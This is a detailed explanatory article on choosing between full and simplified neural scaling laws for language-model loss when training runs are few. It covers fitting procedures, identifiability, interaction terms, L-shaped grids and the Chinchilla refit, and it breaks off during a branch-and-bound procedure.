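# Full or simplified scaling law: choosing a formula when training runs are few

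## Scaling laws, their parameters and how they are fitted

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's loss from the resources used to train it. For language models, the inputs are usually N, the number of model parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and D, the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss, L, measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in ten. Loss falls as N and D grow, and over wide ranges the decline is regular enough for a short formula to describe.

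Researchers fit scaling laws to small training runs because large ones take too much computation to experiment with. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes ten thousand times as much computation as one with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically train their largest models only once. A developer therefore first trains small models on a grid of (N, D) pairs, records the loss at each pair, adjusts the formula's constants to match those losses, and uses the formula to forecast the loss of the large run.

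Those constants are the law's parameters, which are distinct from the model parameters that N counts. The laws in common use have between three and nine parameters, and there are often not many more training runs than that. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that those reporting their number of data points used from 4 to several hundred per law, mostly fewer than 50.

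### The candidate formulas

The table lists seven formulas. One law is nested in another if it can be obtained by fixing, tying or removing some of the other law's parameters. The larger law is then the full law, and the smaller one is the simplified law.

| Law | Formula | Parameters of the law | Place in the nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable power law with a floor | L = E + A/N^α | 3 | Additive law with B = 0 |
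| Tied additive law | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^α | 4 | Additive law with α = β |
| Kaplan form | L = ((N₀/N)^α + D₀/D)^k | 4 | Coupled law with E = 0 and β = 1 |
| Additive law | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 | Coupled law with k = 1; explicit-interaction law with F = 0 |
| Coupled law | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 | Contains the four laws above |
| Additive law with an explicit interaction term | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + F/(N^γ D^δ) | 8 | Contains the additive law |
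| Farseer law | L = exp(a₁N^a₂ + a₃) + exp(b₁N^b₂ + b₃) · D^(−exp(c₁N^c₂ + c₃)) | 9 | Only approximates the additive law |

In the one-variable law, E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model grew. The rest, A/N^α, is the reducible loss. With α = 0.3, a tenfold increase in N halves the reducible loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same formula with data or compute in place of N. It also shows that log(L − E) = log A − α log N, so the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes, which makes such laws easy to recognise on a graph.

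Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted pure power laws, with no constant for the loss floor. Their exponent for model size was about 0.076, so doubling N multiplies the whole loss by 0.95. They saw no flattening in their runs but noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Later studies added the constant to get a better fit. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts this history and then drops the constant again, because two parameters per curve make different architectures easier to compare.

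Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the additive law after training over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters, and B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The law has become known as the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained using its predictions.

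Tying α to β removes one parameter of the law and implies that the best ratio of tokens to model parameters is the same at every scale. For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, the additive law has its lowest loss where N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), so equal exponents make both grow as the square root of C. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which are close enough to one half to make the tie reasonable but don't prove it. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, pooled 485 published models and likewise suspected that scaling laws have fewer degrees of freedom than researchers usually assume. They also tried a stronger simplification, taking A and α from another study. From checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, this simplified law predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter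 model to within 1%, but for the OPT family, extrapolating from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters, the error was 37%.

No version of the additive law has an interaction between N and D, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero everywhere. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters therefore lowers the predicted loss by the same amount whether the model is trained on ten billion tokens or a trillion.

The older Kaplan form does have an interaction, because it raises the sum of the two terms to a power. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined that outer power with the floor and the two free exponents of the additive law. The result is the coupled law, and its extra parameter k is the coupling exponent. Writing u for the sum inside the brackets, its mixed derivative is

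k(k − 1) · u^(k−2) · αA/N^(α+1) · βB/D^(β+1).

This derivative is zero at k = 1 and negative for k between 0 and 1. A negative value means that more data makes additional model parameters more useful, and that more parameters make additional data more useful. Videau and colleagues estimated the derivative directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming any scaling law, and found it mostly negative across a grid of 404 runs. Their fitted k lay between 0.31 and 0.45 on two large grids and between 0.77 and 0.90 on two other datasets, so the strength of the interaction evidently varies with the data and the training recipe. The outer power does not change the formula for the best allocation, because whatever minimises u also minimises u^k, but it does change the fitted values that go into the formula.

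A more obvious way to add an interaction is to append a product term, F/(N^γ D^δ), to the additive law. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) saw an interaction in the additive law's errors and considered the product term, but chose the coupled law instead, for a reason they took from Videau and colleagues. The product term has the mixed derivative γδF/(N^(γ+1) D^(δ+1)), so F must be negative to match the observed negative interaction. But a negative term raises the loss as N grows, because it shrinks towards zero. Videau and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.1, well below α, so this effect fades more slowly than the benefit of size. For a large enough model trained on little data, the formula then predicts that adding parameters makes the loss worse. The coupled law with k = 2 is a case of the product form, as multiplying out the square shows,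 but its F is positive, so its interaction has the wrong sign.

The Farseer law departs furthest from the additive form. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, built it from about 1,000 training runs that took roughly 3 million GPU hours. They first fitted a separate power law in D at each model size, then looked for smooth functions of N that reproduced the coefficients and exponents. The resulting law has three exponential functions of N, which give the loss that remains with unlimited data, the size of the data term and the rate at which data reduces that term. The additive law is not an exact special case. Setting b₁ = c₁ = 0 gives a data term of the form B/D^β, but the remaining model-size term, exp(a₁N^a₂ + a₃), resembles E + A/N^α only when a₂ is negative and a₁N^a₂ is small.

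A full law can fit the runs used to fit it at least as well as a simplified law nested in it, because it can reproduce the simplified law exactly. Given a good enough search, the coupled law's fitting error will therefore be no higher than the additive law's, so a lower error is not by itself a reason to prefer the coupled law. Neither the Farseer law nor the additive law is guaranteed to fit at least as well as the other.

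### The usual fit

Most researchers still fit these formulas with the procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) calls the additive law arguably the most popular choice and describes the standard fitting steps in detail.

1. For each run, compute the residual r = log(predicted loss) − log(observed loss). For small errors this is nearly the relative error, so r = 0.01 means a prediction about 1% too high.
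2. Turn each residual into a penalty with the Huber function, which is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond it. Large residuals then count in proportion to their size and not to its square, which limits the pull of a single bad run. (This δ is a setting of the fit, not the exponent in the product term.)
3. Average the penalties over all runs, and minimise the average with L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill using the slope and an estimate of the curvature built up from its recent steps.
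4. Repeat from many starting points and keep the best result. The surface has many local minima, and a single descent can end in a poor one.

For the additive law, the original starting grid has five values for log E, six each for log A and log B, and five each for α and β, giving 4,500 descents. Fitting the logarithms keeps E, A and B positive and puts their very different magnitudes on one scale.

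Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.001. Scaling-law predictions are commonly off by several tenths of a percent, so at that setting most residuals fall in the linear part of the Huber loss and the fit behaves much like one that minimises absolute errors. Videau and colleagues used 0.05, as did Bryant and Liu (2026) in *Practical Scaling Laws*. At 0.05 nearly every residual is in the quadratic part, and the fit is close to ordinary least squares. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that 0.001 did best in a sweep of δ from 0.01 down to 0.000001.

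Fitting methods also vary. Choshen and colleagues minimised plain squared error with a standard curve-fitting routine because L-BFGS often failed to converge. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares the two approaches for the additive law. On runs kept out of the fit, the law's average Huber loss (in units of 10⁻⁵) was 9.0 with L-BFGS and 10.6 with the squared-error routine on one set, and 9.8 and 9.9 respectively on another. More complex laws need a longer search. Bryant and Liu ran 30 random starts for most formulas and 200 for Farseer.

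Much of the difficulty in fitting arises because a coefficient and its exponent can compensate for each other. For a model with a billion parameters, raising α by 0.01 shrinks A/N^α by almost a fifth, and raising A by 23% restores it. Bryant and Liu reduce the problem by dividing N by its geometric mean over the runs before fitting, which leaves the formula itself unchanged. The coefficient then becomes the size of the term for a typical run.

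N also needs a consistent definition. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back, while many later studies include them. Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted their law with and without these parameters and found little difference near the fitted runs, but at 25 billion parameters, leaving them out reduced the error by a factor of more than four.

### Overfitting and identifiability

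Even a perfect search can return a law that predicts badly. Two different faults can cause this, and they call for different remedies.

A law overfits when it fits the noise in its runs. (This is different from a network overfitting its training text, which happens especially when the text repeats.) Suppose that the one-variable law holds with a floor of 2.0, and that the reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in N. Models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters should then have losses of 2.80, 2.40 and 2.20. If noise raises the middle loss to 2.42, a law with three parameters can still pass exactly through all three points, so the fitting error is zero. But the fitted floor drops to 1.90, an error five times as large as the noise that caused it, and the predicted loss for a trillion-parameter model is 2.00 instead of the true 2.05. A least-squares fit with the exponent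 fixed at its true value misses all three points slightly and puts the floor at 2.01. Fixing the exponent at a wrong value would introduce a separate error that does not average out with more runs.

A parameter of a scaling law is identifiable from a set of runs if measuring their losses without noise would determine its value. Suppose that the additive law holds exactly, with E = 1.7, B = 400 and β = 0.3, and that every run uses 10 billion tokens while N varies. Then D^β is 1,000 and B/D^β is 0.4 in every run, so the runs determine only the sum E + B/D^β = 2.1, not E, B and β separately. A law with E = 1.9, B = 200 and the other parameters unchanged gives the same sum, and so predicts the same loss for every run. At a trillion tokens, however, the sum is 1.80 under the first law and 1.95 under the second. More runs at 10 billion tokens would not help to choose between them. Because E, B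 and β are three unknowns, identifying them requires runs at a minimum of three different values of D.

If F is zero in the law with an explicit interaction term, γ and δ have no effect on the loss, so no grid, however large, could determine them.

Many parameters of a scaling law are identifiable in principle but weakly determined in practice, so small amounts of noise can change their estimates a lot. Ajroldi and colleagues refitted the additive law to resampled versions of their data and obtained B = 529 with a standard error of about 1,300, while β, at 0.25, had a standard error of only 0.08. The value of B is nearly meaningless on its own because changes in β can compensate for changes in B. Adding a parameter does not always increase this uncertainty. With the coupled law, fitted to the same runs, the standard error of β fell to 0.02.

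The floor, E, is also often poorly determined, because it describes models far larger than any in the grid. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues obtained a floor of 0.45 with the additive law and 0.03 with the coupled law. They do not take the second figure as evidence that loss can fall almost to zero. With k below 1, the reducible loss declines more slowly at large scale, so it can account for part of the loss that the additive law assigns to E, and none of the runs was large enough to distinguish a slowly declining loss from a floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a similar difference on 117 runs, with a floor of 0.22 from the additive law and zero from the Farseer law, and suggests that there may be no theoretical limit to the gains from scale. The mean errors of the two fits were 1.03% and 0.82%, which is weak support for a claim about infinitely large models. Given the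 signs of its fitted parameters, the first term of the Farseer law must shrink to zero as N grows, regardless of how the loss of real models behaves.

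## Terms that need runs varying in both model size and data

An interaction between N and D means that the benefit of extra data depends on model size. Runs that vary only N or only D cannot measure the interaction, and even some sets that vary both cannot. The smallest set that can has four runs, with two model sizes each trained on the same two token budgets.

### A test with four runs

Call the sizes N₁ and N₂ and the budgets D₁ and D₂, with the larger value second. The test compares the change in loss that the extra data brings at each size:

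I = [L(N₂, D₂) − L(N₂, D₁)] − [L(N₁, D₂) − L(N₁, D₁)]

Under the additive law, both brackets equal B/D₂^β − B/D₁^β, so I is zero. The same is true of any law of the form E + f(N) + g(D), so a clearly non-zero I rules out every additive formula, not just one choice of exponents. The floor E also cancels, so the test doesn't require an estimate of it.

Suppose instead that the coupled law holds with k = 0.5. Going from N₁ to N₂ cuts A/N^α from 1 to 0.25, and going from D₁ to D₂ does the same to B/D^β. The reducible loss is the square root of the sum of the two terms.

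| | D₁ (data term 1) | D₂ (data term 0.25) | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ (size term 1) | 1.414 | 1.118 | 0.296 |
| N₂ (size term 0.25) | 1.118 | 0.707 | 0.411 |

The larger model gains more from the extra data, and I is −0.115. The best additive fit to these four runs misses each one by 0.029, a quarter of the size of I. It predicts too high a loss for the small model on little data and the large model on much data, and too low a loss for the other two runs. Ajroldi and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted the additive law to their own grid, where the errors rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones.

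Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, made the same comparison on a grid of five model sizes and four amounts of unique text. The loss gap between 400 million unique tokens and each smaller amount widened as model size increased, whereas the additive law predicts a constant gap. They reason that more text hardly helps a model that is too small to make full use of even the smaller dataset. They trained their models on the same text many times, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary training.

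The test has to use the losses themselves, even though most fits work with logarithms. Losses of 3.70, 2.95, 2.95 and 2.20 are additive and give I = 0, but using their logarithms gives I = −0.067, which falsely indicates an interaction.

If each measured loss has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the four variances add, and I has a standard error of 2σ. An effect of −0.115 is at least two standard errors from zero as long as σ is below 0.029. At σ = 0.057, the standard error is as large as the effect, so the effect can't be reliably distinguished from noise. Averaging over m random seeds at each corner reduces the standard error to 2σ/√m. At this noise level, four seeds per corner, or sixteen runs in total, would put the effect two standard errors from zero.

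Real noise is usually far below 0.029. Ajroldi and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.0027 over five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.0002 to 0.003, depending on batch size and other settings, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text, though three samples give only a rough estimate.

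The example, however, assumes a very wide rectangle. With α = β = 0.35, cutting each term to a quarter takes about 50 times as many model parameters and 50 times as many tokens. If N and D only double, the same law gives I = −0.005, which is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of 0.0054 at σ = 0.0027. Quadrupling both gives −0.018, more than three standard errors from zero, with a single run at each corner. Matching that with the doubled rectangle would take 14 seeds per corner, or 126 units of compute if the smallest run uses one unit, against 25 for the quadrupled rectangle. Someone with few runs should therefore widen the range of N and D before repeating any run.

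Extra seeds also don't reduce errors that all seeds share. Such an error cancels in I if it depends only on model size or only on the token budget, but not if it depends on both. For example, a learning rate that suits every run except the large model on little data would look like an interaction. Videau and colleagues warn that a badly tuned grid can weaken the measured interaction, and they think differences in tuning partly explain why k varies between datasets.

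Checkpoints saved partway through a run raise a similar problem. Ajroldi and colleagues compared losses before and after the learning rate decay at the end of training. The decay lowered the loss more for larger models, and its benefit tended to grow with the length of training. Checkpoints saved before the decay can therefore show a different interaction between model size and data than finished runs do.

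### The mixed derivative across a large grid

One rectangle measures the interaction in only one place. Videau and colleagues mapped it across the 404 runs of the Farseer grid, which spans 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens. Around each point, they fitted a small polynomial surface to the nearest runs, giving closer runs more weight. The coefficient of the surface's product term gives the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D. This is the limit of I divided by the rectangle's side lengths in N and D, as the rectangle shrinks to a point.

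They looked at the first derivatives before the mixed one, and the first derivatives seem almost additive. The benefit of one more model parameter falls about twentyfold for each tenfold increase in N and rises by only about 35% for each tenfold increase in D. The benefit of one more token rises by about 17% for each tenfold increase in N. An additive law would make both cross-effects zero. They are small next to the main trend, which helps explain why an additive law can fit the middle of a grid well.

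The mixed derivative was mostly negative, and its size fell roughly as N^(−1.1) · D^(−1.1). Doubling a large model adds more parameters than doubling a small one, which offsets nearly all of this decline. For a rectangle that doubles both N and D, the interaction I shrinks by only about 20% for each tenfold increase in either, so it does not vanish at the large end of the grid.

The sign of the estimated derivatives is better evidence than their size, because noise alone would make them non-zero everywhere, but positive and negative about equally often. Videau and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still sensitive to noise, the number of neighbouring runs and the degree of the polynomial.

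The coupled law can reproduce the two cross-effects. In logarithmic terms, the first is (1 − k)β times the data term's share of the inner sum, and the second is (1 − k)α times the size term's share. With the values fitted to the same grid (k = 0.41, α = 0.32 and β = 0.39), a data share of 56% gives the measured 0.13 for the first effect. The remaining 44% gives 0.08 for the second, compared with a measured 0.07.

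Leaving out the interaction also changes the compute allocation derived from a scaling law. At the best allocation, a 1% increase in model parameters lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Videau and colleagues estimated this allocation from local slopes of the loss, without assuming a scaling law, and found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell slowly as compute grew. The coupled law reproduced the fall, while the additive law predicted a slight rise. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter, and the other estimates give 20 to 40. But on SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs that the same team trained, the coupled law implies a rising ratio, so the direction is not general.

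### Interaction terms on rays

A ray is a set of runs that all have the same ratio r of tokens to model parameters, so that D = rN. On a ray, the size term and the data term of the additive law are both powers of N. If α and β are also nearly equal, the runs determine little more about A and B than a weighted sum of the two.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that an explicit interaction term, F/(N^γ D^δ), makes matters worse. On a ray this term is also a power of N, with exponent γ + δ. If that exponent is close to α and β too, all three terms have the same shape, and the runs determine only the combination

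A + B/r^β + F/r^δ.

When the runs determine only one combination of three coefficients, the coefficients can change in two independent directions without affecting the fit, compared with one direction for the additive law.

Runs at a second ratio of tokens to parameters determine a second combination of A, B and F, but the three coefficients can still change together in one way without affecting the fit. Suppose that α = β = 0.3 and γ = δ = 0.15, and that half the runs use 20 tokens per parameter and half use 320. Raising A by 27 and B by 100 while lowering F by 106 leaves the predicted losses at both ratios practically unchanged, but it raises the predicted loss for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens by 0.04. Adding runs at a third ratio removes this freedom.

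Kricheli and colleagues say only that three or more ratios may be needed, because real exponents are rarely exactly equal. When they differ, two ratios can in principle identify all the coefficients, but determine them only weakly. This part of their work is a derivation, and their training experiments, on models with 5 to 77 million parameters, covered four laws without a separate product term.

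The coupled law has a similar problem. If α = β, its reducible loss on a ray is (A + B/r^α)^k / N^(αk). Runs on one ray then determine the product αk but not k itself, so a small k with a large α fits as well as a large k with a small α. Counting equations and unknowns again shows that the fit needs at least three ratios.

Four runs that pair each of two model sizes with each of two token budgets always meet this minimum, because they give at least three different ratios of tokens to parameters. For example, models with 250 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained once on 5 billion tokens and once on 20 billion, have ratios of 20, 80, 5 and 20.

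When fitting only the additive law, adding a middle ratio does not help separate A from B. Kricheli and colleagues worked through a design with ratios of 20 and 400 and found that placing one third of the runs at 89 made A and B slightly harder to separate. They still recommend a third ratio when the budget allows, because it can expose a wrong formula. Repeating every run equally shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so the least precisely estimated combination of coefficients stays just as imprecise relative to the others.

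### The trade-off between k and the floor

Even with a full grid of runs, a slow decline is hard to distinguish from a floor, because the effects of a smaller k and a lower floor nearly cancel within the grid. The table shows how the estimated floor changed when Videau and colleagues, and in one case Ajroldi and colleagues, fitted both laws to the same runs.

| Runs | Fitted k | Floor E, additive law | Floor E, coupled law |
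|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Farseer | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Farseer, code | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.85 |

The coupled law lowers the floor by about 0.4 to 0.6 where k is 0.41 or less, but by only 0.05 or 0.06 where k is 0.77.

A simpler case shows why the runs cannot settle the matter. Let x be training compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run, and compare two laws:

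L = 1.000 + 2.000/x^0.10

L = 0.823 + 2.175/x^0.09

Between x = 1 and x = 100, the two laws differ by at most about 0.002, less than the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. But their floors differ by 0.18, and at a million times the compute of the smallest run, the first law gives a loss of 1.50 and the second 1.45. Distinguishing them would require runs large enough for the loss to flatten visibly.

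The usual error bars do not show this. When Videau and colleagues refitted both laws to five different subsets of the Farseer runs, the floor's standard deviation was 0.01 for the additive law and 0.02 for the coupled law, although the two floors are 0.42 apart. Refitting on subsets keeps the formula fixed, so it measures only how much an estimate depends on the choice of runs. Videau and colleagues also excluded negative floors from the search, so the coupled law's estimate of 0.03 is close to the lowest value allowed.

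The ambiguity has little effect on forecasts slightly beyond the grid, because the laws that fit well still nearly agree there. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret E as the entropy of text or as a limit on future progress.

### The L-shaped grid

In a full grid, the runs that train the largest models on the most data use most of the compute. Videau and colleagues proposed leaving those runs out. Their L-shaped grid includes runs of the smallest models on every token budget, which show how loss falls with D, and runs of every model size on the smallest budgets, which show how loss falls with N.

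This reduced the training compute about tenfold on the Farseer runs, from 5.0 × 10²² to 5.1 × 10²¹ operations, and slightly less than fivefold on SK-Grid, from 3.1 × 10²¹ to 6.5 × 10²⁰. The table gives the average prediction error, in percent, on runs kept out of the fit.

| Runs | Grid and law | Inside the full grid's range | Larger N | Larger D | Far beyond in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Full grid, additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
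| Farseer | L-shape, additive | 2.51 | 4.32 | 3.29 | 9.82 |
| Farseer | L-shape, coupled | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| SK-Grid | Full grid, additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| SK-Grid | L-shape, additive | 2.19 | 6.09 | 3.63 | 14.63 |
| SK-Grid | L-shape, coupled | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

The coupled law fitted on the smaller L-shaped grid predicted about as well as the additive law fitted on the full grid, and usually better. The additive law predicted badly everywhere when fitted on the L-shaped grid. The L-shaped and full grids gave nearly the same coupling exponent, 0.45 and 0.41 respectively on the Farseer runs and 0.31 for both on SK-Grid.

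Two details weaken the comparison. The last column is based on only seven runs for Farseer and three for SK-Grid. In both L-shaped fits to SK-Grid, the coefficient A ended at the upper limit of the search (10⁴ for the additive law and 10⁷ for the coupled law). Neither is an unrestricted best fit, so part of the additive law's 14.63% error may come from the limit.

The L-shaped grid works only if the assumed formula is right, because it omits the runs that would measure the interaction directly. The thinnest possible L, with one small model trained on every budget and every model trained on one short budget, contains no complete rectangle. In the earlier example, it would include only the losses of 1.414, 1.118 and 1.118. An additive law and the coupled law with k = 0.5 both match those three runs exactly, but they predict 0.822 and 0.707 respectively for the missing corner.

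More runs along the edges do not remove the problem. One can add a term of the form c · [g(N) − g(N₁)] · [h(D) − h(D₁)] to any law, where N₁ is the small model's size and D₁ is the short budget. One bracket is zero on each edge, so the term changes nothing on the L, but it can change the loss everywhere else by any amount. The coupled law avoids this by using the curvature of the loss along the edges to determine k, which then determines the interaction in the interior. If real losses do not follow that relationship, runs along the edges cannot reveal it.

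The L-shaped set of runs that Videau and colleagues used covers more than one small model, so it contains some narrow rectangles, all near the edges. On their held-out runs, the link held well for two grids. The result was less clear on the Farseer code runs, where the interaction is weaker. Fitting to the L gave k = 0.90 instead of 0.77, and the coupled law's errors were 1.39% for larger models and 1.14% for longer training. The nine-parameter Farseer law, fitted to the same L, had lower errors of 0.96% and 0.91%.

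It is sensible to train at least one more model away from both edges, moderately large in N and in D, and to keep it out of the fit. This run completes a wide rectangle with three runs already on the L, and it takes far less compute than the far corner of a full grid, where both are largest.

### Letting the fit choose the next run

The L-shaped grid is fixed before training starts, but a researcher can instead choose each run based on the results so far. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. It requires a formula, a list of affordable candidate runs with their costs, and a target region of large runs whose losses the researcher wants to predict.

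1. Train the cheapest candidates, 2.5 for each parameter of the law.
2. Fit the law from 64 starting points, and group the resulting solutions by what they predict for the target region. Several groups may fit the existing runs about equally well.
3. For each remaining candidate, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty about the target region. Part of the reduction comes from narrowing the predictions within a group, and part from ruling out whole groups.
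4. Divide that reduction by the candidate's cost raised to the power 0.4, and train the candidate with the highest score.
5. Refit, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The exponent of 0.4 is a compromise between 0, which led the method to spend small budgets on a few compute-heavy runs, and 1, which led it to choose too many small, uninformative ones. At 0.4, a run that uses 100 times as much compute as another has to reduce the uncertainty about six times as much to be chosen.

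Li, Li and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of existing runs and revealed each run's loss only when the method selected that run. For Farseer, they fitted the nine-parameter law to runs selected from the 404-run grid and used it to predict the losses of seven much larger runs. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target losses that the law explains. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative R² means they are worse than always predicting the average.

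| Way of choosing runs | 1% of the compute | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Always the cheapest | −0.89 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Lowest target uncertainty, judged from one best fit | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Full method | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A fit to all 404 runs gave 0.91, so a tenth of the compute was enough. Most of the gain over choosing runs at random comes from aiming at the target region. Keeping track of several competing fits added almost nothing here, though it helped more on some of the other collections. Choosing only runs that use little compute did poorly, which suggests that the L-shaped grid works well both because it covers the full range of N and of D and because it uses little compute.

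Using 10% of the compute did slightly better than using all of it, which also hints that the formula is not quite right. Extra runs would improve the forecast on average if the formula held exactly, but when it holds only approximately, low-compute runs can pull the fit away from the large runs that matter. Li, Li and colleagues give this explanation and warn that their method may be unreliable when the formula is badly wrong. The method scores candidate runs by assuming the formula, so it does not favor a run whose only use would be to test that formula.

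The savings are also harder to get with a small budget, because the opening step alone takes 12 or 13 runs for the additive law and 15 for the coupled law, which may be all the runs a small project can do. Starting from a single run instead seems to make little difference. Averaged over all the collections, it gave an R² of 0.67 at 5% of the compute, against 0.68 with the standard start, and the two were equal at 10%.

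*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) applies a related idea to a law with compute as its only input. It searches over model size, token budget and training settings together, starting with runs that use little compute and gradually allowing larger ones, and uses a statistical model to predict the losses of untrained runs. This reduces the compute needed to find the best loss at each budget. However, the resulting law does not take N and D as separate inputs, so it cannot describe an interaction between them.

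## Separating a bad fit from a bad formula

Comparing two laws by their prediction errors is fair only if the optimiser found the best parameter values for each. If it stopped before finding them, the law will look worse than it is. This is more likely with full laws because they have more parameters to fit, so a useful extra parameter can appear worthless. For example, Videau and colleagues suspect that the nine-parameter Farseer law did poorly in their tests partly because it is hard to fit.

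They find that the search can easily fail even for laws with few parameters. Because A and B are so much larger than the exponents, a step that suits one parameter may be far too large or small for another. The fitting loss (the average penalty that the fit minimises) is also nearly flat over wide regions, so an optimiser can stop far from the minimum, especially if it estimates slopes from small trial steps instead of calculating them exactly.

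Some failed fits are easy to detect when one law is nested in another. If the coupled law ends with a higher fitting loss than the additive law nested in it, the search has failed to find the best fit, and the coupled law's errors on held-out points are not evidence against the formula.

### The Chinchilla replication

The best-known failed search for a scaling law's coefficients is in the paper that introduced the additive law. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best compute allocation in three ways. Two supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the direct fit of the additive law implied about 70. That discrepancy could easily be mistaken for a flaw in the formula.

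Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering data on the runs from a published figure. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its point, and read its loss to within about 0.01 from the point's colour. They then refitted the law to 240 runs, leaving out five with unusually high losses.

| | Published fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
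|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for N at the best allocation | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refitted law implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. Both fits used the same formula, so the discrepancy came from the fitting.

Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it divides the objective and its slopes by the number of runs. L-BFGS stops when its progress falls below a preset tolerance, so with the smaller objective it stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

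Rounding also made the published law less accurate. The main text gives β as 0.28, but the paper's source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13% too large, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Rounding explains most of the published law's poor match to the runs, but Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the ratio of 70 to the early stopping.

The early stopping also made the error bars far too narrow, because Hoffmann and colleagues' refits to resampled data each stopped near the starting point and gave nearly the same answer. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 4,000 resampled versions of the data and got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would require 50²,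 or 2,500, times as many runs as the refit used. That is about 600,000 runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500.

The failed fit also made a simplified law look worse than it was. It gave α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, so setting the two exponents equal seemed to discard a real difference. In the refit they differ by only 0.018, about the standard error of either one, so the four-parameter law with equal exponents is a reasonable candidate for these runs.

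The five omitted runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Including them raised β to 0.452 and B to 12,530 (standard error 61,650), but left the exponent for N at 0.512. Besiroglu and colleagues could not tell why the losses in these runs were so high. The additive law may fail for models trained on so little data, or something may have gone wrong in the runs.

### Certifying the minimum

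An ordinary search gives the lowest fitting loss it found, but not how much lower the true minimum might be. To find out, Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of parameter values at once.

Before searching, they rewrite the law so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss of every run. They replace A with C, the size term for the smallest model in the runs, and α with r = e^(−α). The size term for a model with N parameters is then C · r^s, where s = log(N/N_min) is never negative. The data term changes in the same way.

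1. Take a box of parameter values, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.
2. Calculate every run's loss at the lower limits and again at the upper limits. All laws in the box make predictions between these two values.
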